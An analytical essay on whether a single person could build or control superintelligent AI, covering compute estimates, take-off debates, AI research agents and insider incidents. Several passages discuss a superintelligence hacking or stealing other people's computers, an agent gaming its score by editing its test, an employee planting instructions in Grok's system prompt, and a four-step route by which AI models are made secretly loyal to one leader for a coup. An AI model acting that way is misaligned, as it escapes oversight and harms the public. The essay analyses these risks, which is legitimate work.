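The claim that has attracted the most attention is that one consumer graphics card, the kind people buy to play video games, could both run and train an AI with human ability. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) explains how much computing power running it would take. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a computer can replace each signal with one operation, it needs at most 10^14 operations (FLOP) per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090 card can do 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one such card could match the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient.

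The weak point is the assumption of one operation per signal. Byrnes adapts his calculation from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for up to 100 operations per signal and 10^15 signals a second. Those upper values give 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 1,200 cards. Byrnes replies that copying every detail of a neuron would be wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate each transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. He guesses that avoiding such waste reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but he doesn't justify the number.

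It is also uncertain how much memory such an AI would need. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes, so the higher figure would take five cards, which would be little obstacle to a determined individual. But Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, thinks training would need about 1,000 graphics chips because of its memory requirements.

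For training, Byrnes reasons that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP per second is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In the 2025 essay, he suggests training might take a thousandth of the computation developers used in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what this much computation would cost at the price Vergnes paid for computing time.

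| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2 × 10^22 | 13,000 dollars |
| Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 dollars |
| One commenter's estimate for a human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | 200,000 dollars |
| Twenty years at 10^17 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^25 | 42 million dollars |

Even at the lowest figure, training would take an RTX 4090 more than seven years, so training on one gaming card is plausible only if the true requirement is much smaller. But the eight-chip machine that Vergnes rented could do the same training in 24 days. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are still cheap to rent and almost impossible to trace.

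His conclusion that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such an AI is reasonable for the first three rows of the table. In the fourth, the cost is close to that of a frontier language model, which is more than an individual could afford. The table also covers only one successful run. Researchers would have to discover many settings that evolution adjusted over hundreds of millions of years, and a hundred failed runs at the lowest price would cost 1.3 million dollars. They could reduce this cost by abandoning most of the failures early and testing many ideas on smaller versions.

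### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate an AI that seems irrelevant from a superintelligent one. The count starts when the new AI first does something impressive that points towards general intelligence, such as helping with AI research or opening a large new market. *AI 2027*, a scenario about language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

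He expects most of the work to come before that point. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks they then struggle to go beyond what people know. The new AI would have to build its own understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that anything that might stop such an AI from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it reached human ability, its developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and combine what the copies had learned.

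Byrnes then challenges anyone who expects a gradual take-off to name a bottleneck that would let an AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck on a detail, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for how the brain handles it.

On this account, the crossing takes two years at most, and a single training run might pass both milestones in the same week, even if the AI does not improve itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. In most stories of sudden take-off, AIs that do research multiply the effort. Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to fall sharply, which would be a sudden large increase in k in the growth equation, whatever the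 value of p. He thinks Yudkowsky overrates self-improvement, because an AI that could do excellent AI research would already have passed the dangerous point.

Doing thirty person-years of work in two years would take fifteen full-time researchers, so someone working alone could manage only the bottom of the range. But that person would not have to repeat the earlier work. Byrnes thinks the researchers making the most dangerous progress study small models and publish their results and code openly, so someone who read it all might have little left to add. This fills a gap in Carlson's argument that one person can make the final advance because many others have done the preparatory work.

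The inventor would still have very little hardware. If each copy of the AI needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run at human speed, ten H100s could run about 100 copies, while a laboratory with 100,000 H100s could run about a million. To keep a lead, the AI would need to take over other people's computers before a laboratory learned the method. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to do this within days or weeks by hacking, earning or stealing what it needs. One commenter replied that chips and robots depend on long supply chains, which an AI could not replace without slow experiments in the physical world. This is a reason to doubt that the AI could do without people, but it would not stop the AI from hacking into existing computers.

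### Whether a weaker version would come first

Greenblatt applies Christiano's argument to this scenario in his comments on the essay. He expects somebody to have a crude brain-like method before anybody has an efficient one. The crude method would need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, so only organisations with large clusters could use it. He thinks one of them would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The time needed to make the method efficient is the bottleneck Byrnes asked for.

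Greenblatt also doubts that a simple method can be perfected quickly. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching their present ability took years of work. Another commenter suggested that the brain's method might combine 20 separate innovations. Evolution proceeds in small steps that are each useful, so an AI with a few of the 20 should also be useful. A third compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but a copy built one part at a time may do nothing until the last part is added. This comparison answers the argument from evolution well, but it is not evidence that the brain is like the engine.

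Byrnes replied that a partial version would not seem impressive because language models could already do whatever it did. Greenblatt then asked why developers would not combine the two by using human writing to get more out of an early version. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it. He compared language models to the Go programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo, which were respectable but used the wrong approach.

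The comparison supports Greenblatt's view more than Byrnes's. The first version of AlphaGo began by imitating human games, so the new approach benefited from being combined with imitation. AlphaGo also came from a wealthy laboratory with a lot of compute, and it competed against programs that were already fairly strong. If the next kind of AI arrives in the same way, language models will be doing a large share of human work by then, and a company will probably build their successor.

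Greenblatt used later versions of the Go program to estimate how much compute it takes to cross the human range. Going from a skilled amateur to a level far above the world champion took roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. If training to the lower level cost $13,000, training to the higher level would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Greenblatt expects real progress near the top of the human range to be slower, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 40,000 times the compute and cost around $500 million. Better methods would lower these figures, but finding them would take time.

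In July 2026, Byrnes added a reply to people who cite language models as proof that AI methods need a long series of improvements. He refers readers to his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, which argues that few of the gains came from better learning algorithms. He relies partly on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), which attributes much of the apparent progress in algorithms to better data. Byrnes expects the new AI to need neither human data nor much compute, so whole categories of improvement would not apply to it, and the rest would come faster because experiments would need little compute.

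This reply weakens the comparison with language models, but it can't support much of the argument. Byrnes himself says such comparisons are not strong evidence either way. The reply also assumes that the new AI needs little compute from an early stage, which Greenblatt disputes.

Greenblatt put the chance of the extreme version at about 3 per cent: a team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years, so the 3 per cent estimate does not apply to it. Greenblatt gave about a 10 per cent chance to the broader possibility that, before AI can fully automate AI research, anyone makes a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress. He thought people working on AI safety tended to underrate it.

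### Whether knowledge takes too long to acquire

In *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, Paquette (2020) argues that no single breakthrough could cause a sudden take-off, because an AI would still have to acquire knowledge. People would need at least a year to teach it the equivalent of a high-school education, and it would need at least another year to read every book. Paquette also argues that a system cannot learn what words mean by processing a lot of text alone, because meanings are social conventions that someone has to teach.

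Language models have made most of this out of date. They learn to use words from text alone, and Vergnes's small model processed in under two days an amount of text that would take a person about 370 years to read, day and night. Byrnes thinks the new AI could go from knowing nothing to adult ability in a couple of weeks, by running faster than a brain and learning from many experiences in parallel. It would not know everything by then, but it could study an unfamiliar subject for a day and surpass the experts.

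Paquette's objection still holds where knowledge has to come from the physical world. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and losing a game does no harm. Biology experiments and negotiations take a fixed amount of time, and mistakes can have serious consequences. An AI that learns from its own experience might meet this limit sooner than a language model, which starts with a record of human experience. The limit would slow some uses of a superintelligence, such as developing new physical technology, but would barely slow mathematics or programming.

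### Whether language models will get there first

Byrnes's scenario depends on language models stopping short of superintelligence. In June 2025, he wrote that they would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He also expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming software, and never become autonomous researchers.

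The second prediction already looks doubtful. OpenAI's agents now complete many short research tasks on their own, which no search engine can do, but they still do little high-level planning. Progress remains uneven. Epoch AI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on its general capabilities index and led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

Byrnes responded to the first wave of AI discoveries in mathematics with *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), where he argues that imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Suppose an untrained model has a 1 in 10^100 chance of solving a problem, imitation raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and RL raises it to 90 per cent. Imitation has then doubled the chance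 about 322 times, and RL about 10 times.

He adds that mathematicians can follow the new results using concepts they already have. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with only the rules of chess and Go and surpassed centuries of human ideas about both games in training runs of up to 72 hours. Some commenters objected that a small change can matter more than a large one, since the last 10 doublings turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning is very important in practice.

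Byrnes's distinction may be sound, but it does little to support his forecast, because a language model that can do most AI research with human concepts could still speed up that research enormously. He also admits that he struggles to turn the limitation into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but he only leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity. His claim rules out so little that nothing that happened in 2026 could refute it. The results should still lower confidence in his premise, because language models have moved well into the kind of work he expected them never to do.

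If language models automate AI research, they may discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts they will, and says he would be just as worried about what came next if they did. But who makes the discovery matters a great deal for the rogue programmer problem, and in that case the organisations with the most AI researchers and compute would probably make it first.

Even a discovery made by a human might favour large companies. Alexander notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the compute, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new method could run it at full scale almost immediately. He gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as important as the Transformer within three years, based on the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they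 already have. Byrnes guesses that the method he has in mind is 5 to 25 years away.

Alexander also thinks that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works, which would leave room for outsiders. But the outsiders pursuing them are well funded. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, three start-ups have each raised about a billion dollars or more. AMI Labs and World Labs are building world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, and Ineffable Intelligence is pursuing reinforcement learning without human data. OpenAI has also hired Shazeer to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. His estimate supports the view that AGI may need a new idea, but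 gives no reason to think that someone with that idea could build it without a company.

### What early evidence would look like

The first sign of a new method of the kind Byrnes describes would probably be that it needed little experience to learn. A writer for the publication Transformer passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. An AI that learned an unfamiliar skill in about as many hours as a person, without first studying human examples, would be important evidence even if it was worse than language models at everything else. A simulation of the cortex that did useful work would also be important evidence, as would a small model whose performance rose much faster with compute than a transformer model's.

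Byrnes gives a more demanding example. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, but a language model trained without any language would never do so. If a population of AIs invented a grammar from scratch, imitation could not explain it.

The current candidates fall well short of this. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model, moved objects it had never seen, but only in short and specific tasks. The head of Odyssey, which also builds world models, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models were roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They will also need far more data to improve, whereas Byrnes expects the method he fears to need little.

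Byrnes nevertheless expects little warning. Language models can do so much that he thinks a rival method will look pointless until it does something they can't, and by then it will be almost finished. Until then, he expects it to be like probabilistic programming today, which has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters but which most people ignore. The new method's developers would not need customers or investors to pay for compute, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the AI than by preparing it for release. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive while the developers are still testing the AI, before they have used it for any real work.

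Researchers notice cheap methods that beat expensive ones, at least when someone publishes the result. The Tiny Recursive Model soon had several imitators, even though it is narrow. A similar paper about a more general method would give specialists some warning, but it would also give the method to everyone who could afford the training. An inventor who kept the method secret would keep the lead, and outsiders might notice nothing, since a few rented chips look the same whatever they are running.

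## What one person can do with AI research agents

Even if one person could afford the computing time for a new kind of AI, somebody would still have to do the research. Byrnes's upper estimate for that research is 30 person-years, which is most of a career. AI agents may remove this limit for a programmer who can direct a hundred of them. "One person" then means a person plus all the agents they can pay for and supervise.

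### Autoresearch

The best-documented example in AI research is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It is a small set of files that lets an AI coding agent improve the training of a small language model overnight, with nobody watching. Karpathy, in *AutoResearch Explorer*, sets out the cycle:

1. The agent reads the training code and a page of instructions that a person has written in ordinary English.
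2. It edits one file, which holds the model's design and training procedure. The edit might change the optimizer, for instance, or the arrangement of the layers.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single chip.
4. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in the training data.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

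The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text (about one letter in English) using the model's predictions, so lower is better. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* points out that the agent can't edit this test. If it could, the easiest way to improve its score might be to change how the code calculates it.

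Karpathy also ran the loop for two days on nanochat, his program for reproducing GPT-2, which he had already tuned by hand. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent ran about 700 experiments on a 12-layer model and found about 20 changes that helped, all of which also improved a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes corrected oversights, such as poor settings for the AdamW optimizer and a missing scaling factor that had left the model's attention spread too thinly over the text.

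In an online exchange with the user rfw300, Karpathy described a second round that cut the time to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the public race in which Jordan tested Muon. Most of what the agent tried was tuning, but it also wrote code for new features of the model's design, and at least two of them helped. rfw300 asked whether better scores on the text test made the model better in general. Part of the answer is that Karpathy uses 22 other tests to judge whether a model matches GPT-2.

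The two rounds made training about 1.22 times as fast. That equals about 40 days of progress at the field's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, and the first round alone equals about three weeks. A leading laboratory would gain less, because its engineers have probably already made most of these corrections.

People have made larger gains, but more slowly. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contributors to modded-nanogpt cut the training time of a smaller model from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, then by another 20 per cent in three months later that year. An 11 per cent cut in two days compares well with that 20 per cent, although the contributors were working on code with much less left to fix. Agents have also improved quickly at this kind of work. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested agents on reproducing 19 known improvements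 from the same speedrun, and they struggled even with detailed hints.

### Why autoresearch does not run away

In autoresearch, an agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which is a large commercial system, does the research and trains a separate model. That model is about as capable as GPT-2 and could not usefully edit a training file. The agent is no better at research after 700 experiments than it was at the start, and its progress probably slows as it uses up the easy improvements. The first round cut training time by 11 per cent, and the second, which used ideas borrowed from people, cut it by 8 per cent.

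For the agent to improve itself, a person would have to set it to work on the model it runs on. The owner of a closed model won't allow that, but anyone can do it with an open-weight model. It would then be hard to test whether the changes worked, because a five-minute run can show whether a small model predicts text slightly better but not whether an AI has become a better researcher. Runs this short would also miss most gains that depend on scale.

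Karpathy predicts that all the laboratories will deal with scale by running swarms of agents on small models and moving the best ideas up to larger ones (Fortune, 2026). He called this "just engineering", but conceded that it is much more complex than working on his 630 lines of code. Testing ideas on the larger models needs a laboratory's compute, but an individual can afford the small-model experiments. Two days on an eight-chip machine costs about $1,150 at the hourly price Karpathy paid, plus the cost of the agent.

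### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides a much more impressive case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that forecasters had expected a solution around 2035.

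In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 sub-agents, while people gave it little more than encouragement. It did not find a proof, but according to Anthropic, it improved a bound in a related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

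In November, Alpöge supplied the direction. Mathematicians already had a proof of a similar statement for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's version of that proof uses a function with repeated zeros at certain points, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a realistic setting that resembled it. This led to a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each imitating one repetition. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge thought that detail alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

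This account comes from an employee of the company that sells Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gives the human more credit, arguing that current AI could not have found the proof without an exceptional mathematician to guide it. The failed attempt in August is only weak evidence for his view, because Claude did not yet have the related OpenAI result that begins Alpöge's timeline on 6 October, and the model may have improved in the meantime.

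Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to take his word that it is correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes using Claude Code and the University of Waterloo's servers to check all 175,187 files, finishing the day after the announcement. By the next day, Rubinstein had also drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide leaves thirteen steps unproved, but it is a lot for one outsider to produce in two days with AI tools that anyone can use.

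#### Compute and access

Anthropic's contribution is harder to establish. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's compute he used, and argues that an ordinary subscription would not have been enough. That is plausible, but it is inferred from his employer and the scale of the result.

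The proof's length is a poor guide to its cost. If each of its 17 million lines takes 12 tokens and a provider charges $25 per million tokens, writing the proof out once would cost about $5,000. A 76,000-line version, which appeared five days later and which Rubinstein also checked, would cost about $23. Nobody outside the company knows how much Claude wrote while searching for the proof. If the search took a hundred times as many tokens as the long version, an outsider would have paid about half a million dollars.

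Alpöge may also have had access to a better model than the public did, since Anthropic was trying an unreleased one on the same problem in August. His success shows that one expert with a strong model can settle a famous problem, but not whether someone outside an AI laboratory could have done it.

It is also unclear how far ahead he was. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of a different proof months earlier, written without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has problems, so it may well fail, but if it succeeds, a person working without AI was not far behind.

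### Other results by one or two people

Alpöge had already succeeded more quickly in July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. A friend had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the World Cup final. Several independent mathematicians have verified the result.

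Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, when OpenAI published a solution in September. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, says that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours and relied on earlier human research. The newsletter Williams writes for put the cost in the millions of dollars. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. Two people could therefore improve on what a company had done with far more money, although one of them worked for OpenAI's main competitor.

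Individuals' published results in AI research itself have been more modest. Karpathy's results amount to a few weeks of progress. Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, adapted autoresearch overnight to a small model that expands search queries, a useful but narrow application.

Commentators disagree about whether agents will soon do as much for AI research as for mathematics. Marcus thinks mathematics is unusual because Lean can check an answer exactly and comes with a library of more than two million lines that people spent years building. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI, while Williams thinks nobody knows whether agents will soon help AI research as much.

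AI research falls between the two views. A training run gives a clear score, so an agent can test ideas without human judgement. But the only sure way to test a better method for training large models is to train a large one, whereas a proof is easier to check than to find. One person with agents should do best where tests take little compute, as with scaffolding, faster code or small changes to trained models.

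### The cost of agents and dependence on a provider

Chan and colleagues' figure for a researcher's working day is 500,000 tokens. At the same assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that day costs $12.50, so an individual spending $1,000 a day could buy roughly the work of 80 researchers. They would finish 30 person-years of work in 94 working days, for about $94,000. If agents could do everything a researcher does, Byrnes's scenario would no longer need a team.

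AI research agents can't yet work reliably without human help. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Agents doing the work of 80 researchers would attempt more than 200 such tasks a day, and at that success rate one person would have to rescue or abandon over 100 of them. Autoresearch avoids this problem because it uses a test to discard failures automatically, but most research has no such test.

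A person who uses a closed model also depends on its provider. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect requests, refuse them or close the account. This might stop someone who openly asked for help taking over other people's machines, but it would do much less against someone whose requests looked like ordinary machine learning. By early April, according to the software company Verdent, more than 66,000 people had starred autoresearch on the code-sharing site GitHub, and users had made 9,600 copies to modify. A provider would probably struggle to pick out one dangerous user among them.

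Using a closed model is also awkward for a secretive inventor, because every experiment passes through the servers of a company that could exploit the discovery. The company's terms may forbid this, but the inventor would have to trust a competitor to follow them.

An open-weight model avoids both problems, since a person can run it on rented chips without the developer's permission. Open-weight agents would be at least three months behind the best ones, and the largest models would cost over $1,000 a day to run. The lag hardly matters for small experiments, because Autoresearch worked with the agents of March 2026 and the best open-weight models are probably about as good by now, even by the longer estimates. A provider's controls therefore matter mainly for work that needs the best agents.

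### Whether agents favour the lone worker

In a race, an individual gains nothing if agents help everyone else more. Suppose a leading company employs 2,000 researchers, giving it 2,000 times the research labour of a person working alone. Once agents do the work, labour depends on compute. With the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI could generate each day, agents could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with 80 for the person spending $1,000 a day. The company's advantage in labour would grow to 250,000 times.

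OpenAI's advantage in speed would grow less than its advantage in labour, because so many agents would duplicate one another's work. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.5, progress depends on the square root of labour, and the company would go from 45 times as fast as the individual to 500 times. OpenAI would not devote all its compute to research agents, but even a tenth of it would make the company 158 times as fast. Agents would widen the gap because the company's lead over an individual is larger in compute than in staff.

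The ratio matters less if nobody else is pursuing the idea, because the person then only has to finish the work, and 80 researchers can finish many projects that one cannot. So agents should help lone workers most with neglected approaches, such as the brain-like methods that worry Byrnes. But agents also make it cheaper for companies to explore approaches they used to ignore. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October, which suggests how widely a company can now search.

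Agents probably shorten leads too. Alpöge's timeline puts the finished proof 41 days after a rival company's announcement. Anyone who publishes a promising idea in AI can expect competitors' agents to start on it the same day, so an inventor who wanted to stay ahead would have to keep quiet, which is hard after a major discovery. Alpöge thought 20 November was a "horrible" moment to announce the proof, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), but he could not bear to hold it back.

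The individuals who have achieved the most with agents were already exceptional. If agents mainly multiply good judgement, few people will be able to make a major advance with them. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that this limit may not last, because Claude produced a new theorem with little more than encouragement. But the person encouraging it had access to a model that nobody outside Anthropic could use.

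## One person inside a leading laboratory

An insider starts with everything that an outsider would have to invent, buy or copy. The laboratory has already built its best ideas into its models and paid for the chips and the training runs. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of this advantage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude, which mathematicians outside Anthropic could not have used.

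### What an insider can reach

Laboratories often use a model internally for months before releasing it, and they never release some models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans in August to release a model that its staff were using heavily for programming, agent work and generating data. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

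The gap had apparently widened by November. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements. For a rough sense of scale, suppose an internal model is three months ahead of the best public one. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public one, so the insider is six months ahead of the assembler. If compute and software together double every 2.6 months, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about five times the compute.

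An insider may also have access to far more AI labour than an outsider. By Chan and colleagues' figures, one ten-thousandth of the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day would do the work of 2,000 researchers, while $1,000 a day would buy an outsider the work of 80.

But an insider has no lead over the laboratory itself. Someone who copies a model's weights has the same model as their former colleagues and far fewer chips to run it on. One person makes the most difference when the laboratory is holding back. If a company had a model that could automate AI research, and its staff had agreed not to use it that way for six months, one person who broke the agreement might bring take-off forward by up to six months. Such a pause is conceivable, since some of the people Mills describes want companies to stop training new models.

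### The changes to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and it answers users on the social network X. In 2025, employees twice changed its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). Users could read Grok's system prompt, and after several of them found the new line, xAI removed it.

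The second change, which was more conspicuous, was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok then raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions for several hours. The change came to light when users reported the strange answers. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks and decided to publish its prompts.

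One person was able to change what Grok, a widely used chatbot, told the public, three months after a similar incident at xAI. The change was technically very small. It did not alter the weights or make Grok more capable, and xAI could undo it by deleting some text. People also noticed it quickly because the results were public. If someone altered a model that only staff used, far fewer people would be able to notice.

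### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later accused him of maliciously interfering with the training of AI models. Mo and Goh (2024) report for Reuters that ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he sabotaged his team's training work by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. Tian did not immediately respond to Reuters' messages.

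Posts on Chinese social media put the damage as high as $10 million. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, reports that ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or large models. The rumoured $10 million is about 1 per cent of the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. News reports don't establish how long the interference lasted or how ByteDance traced it. The company confirmed the dismissal about two months after it happened, and only after the posts had spread.

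In December 2024, Tian and four co-authors won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. TechNode (2024) lists him as the lead author and says ByteDance's commercialisation technology department did the work with a Beijing university. The paper presents a faster way to generate images, in which a model starts with a coarse picture and predicts finer and finer versions.

If ByteDance's allegations are true, someone capable of first-rate research was also willing to damage his colleagues' work. That combination is worrying, but it produced nothing close to a decisive advance. He did the research with others and anyone could read it, and the alleged sabotage could only have slowed a model's development.

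### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, went undetected for much longer. According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that lets thousands of them work as one supercomputer. By early 2023 he was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

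According to the March 2024 indictment, Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and questioned him. The company found the earlier copying only at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself as his start-up's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. By then, about nineteen months had passed since the first theft.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).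 The US government still sanctioned five Chinese entities over it in October (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

Ding's documents explained how to build and run computers for AI, but anyone using the documents would still need a chip factory and a large engineering staff. Klaus Fuchs's information about the atomic bomb was valuable because the Soviet Union already had a huge project that could use it, and a start-up could do much less with Ding's documents.

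Stolen weights would be more dangerous than stolen blueprints, because a thief could run a finished model immediately on rented chips. But they would be harder to take unnoticed, because a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, far more data than two thousand pages.

None of these people made AI more capable. But the cases are a poor guide to what a careful insider could do, because they are the ones that were discovered. They also involve fairly ordinary employees without authority over the laboratory's main training runs.

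### Doing without the staff

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one leader, seize control of a country. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people may refuse. If AI can do all these jobs, a leader no longer needs their agreement.

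The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar said in April 2025 that this was far beyond existing systems, but thought that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies. The most important route for the rogue programmer problem begins inside a laboratory:

1. The laboratory replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity.
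2. Access to the most capable models narrows to a few people, for reasons of security or safety. The head of the laboratory keeps access.
3. The head tells the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the head. No law may forbid this, so the AI complies.
4. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and governments and armed forces eventually adopt models that will obey the head in a crisis.

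A conventional coup may need only a few battalions if other forces don't intervene. The last step would let one person use equivalent force without persuading any soldiers.

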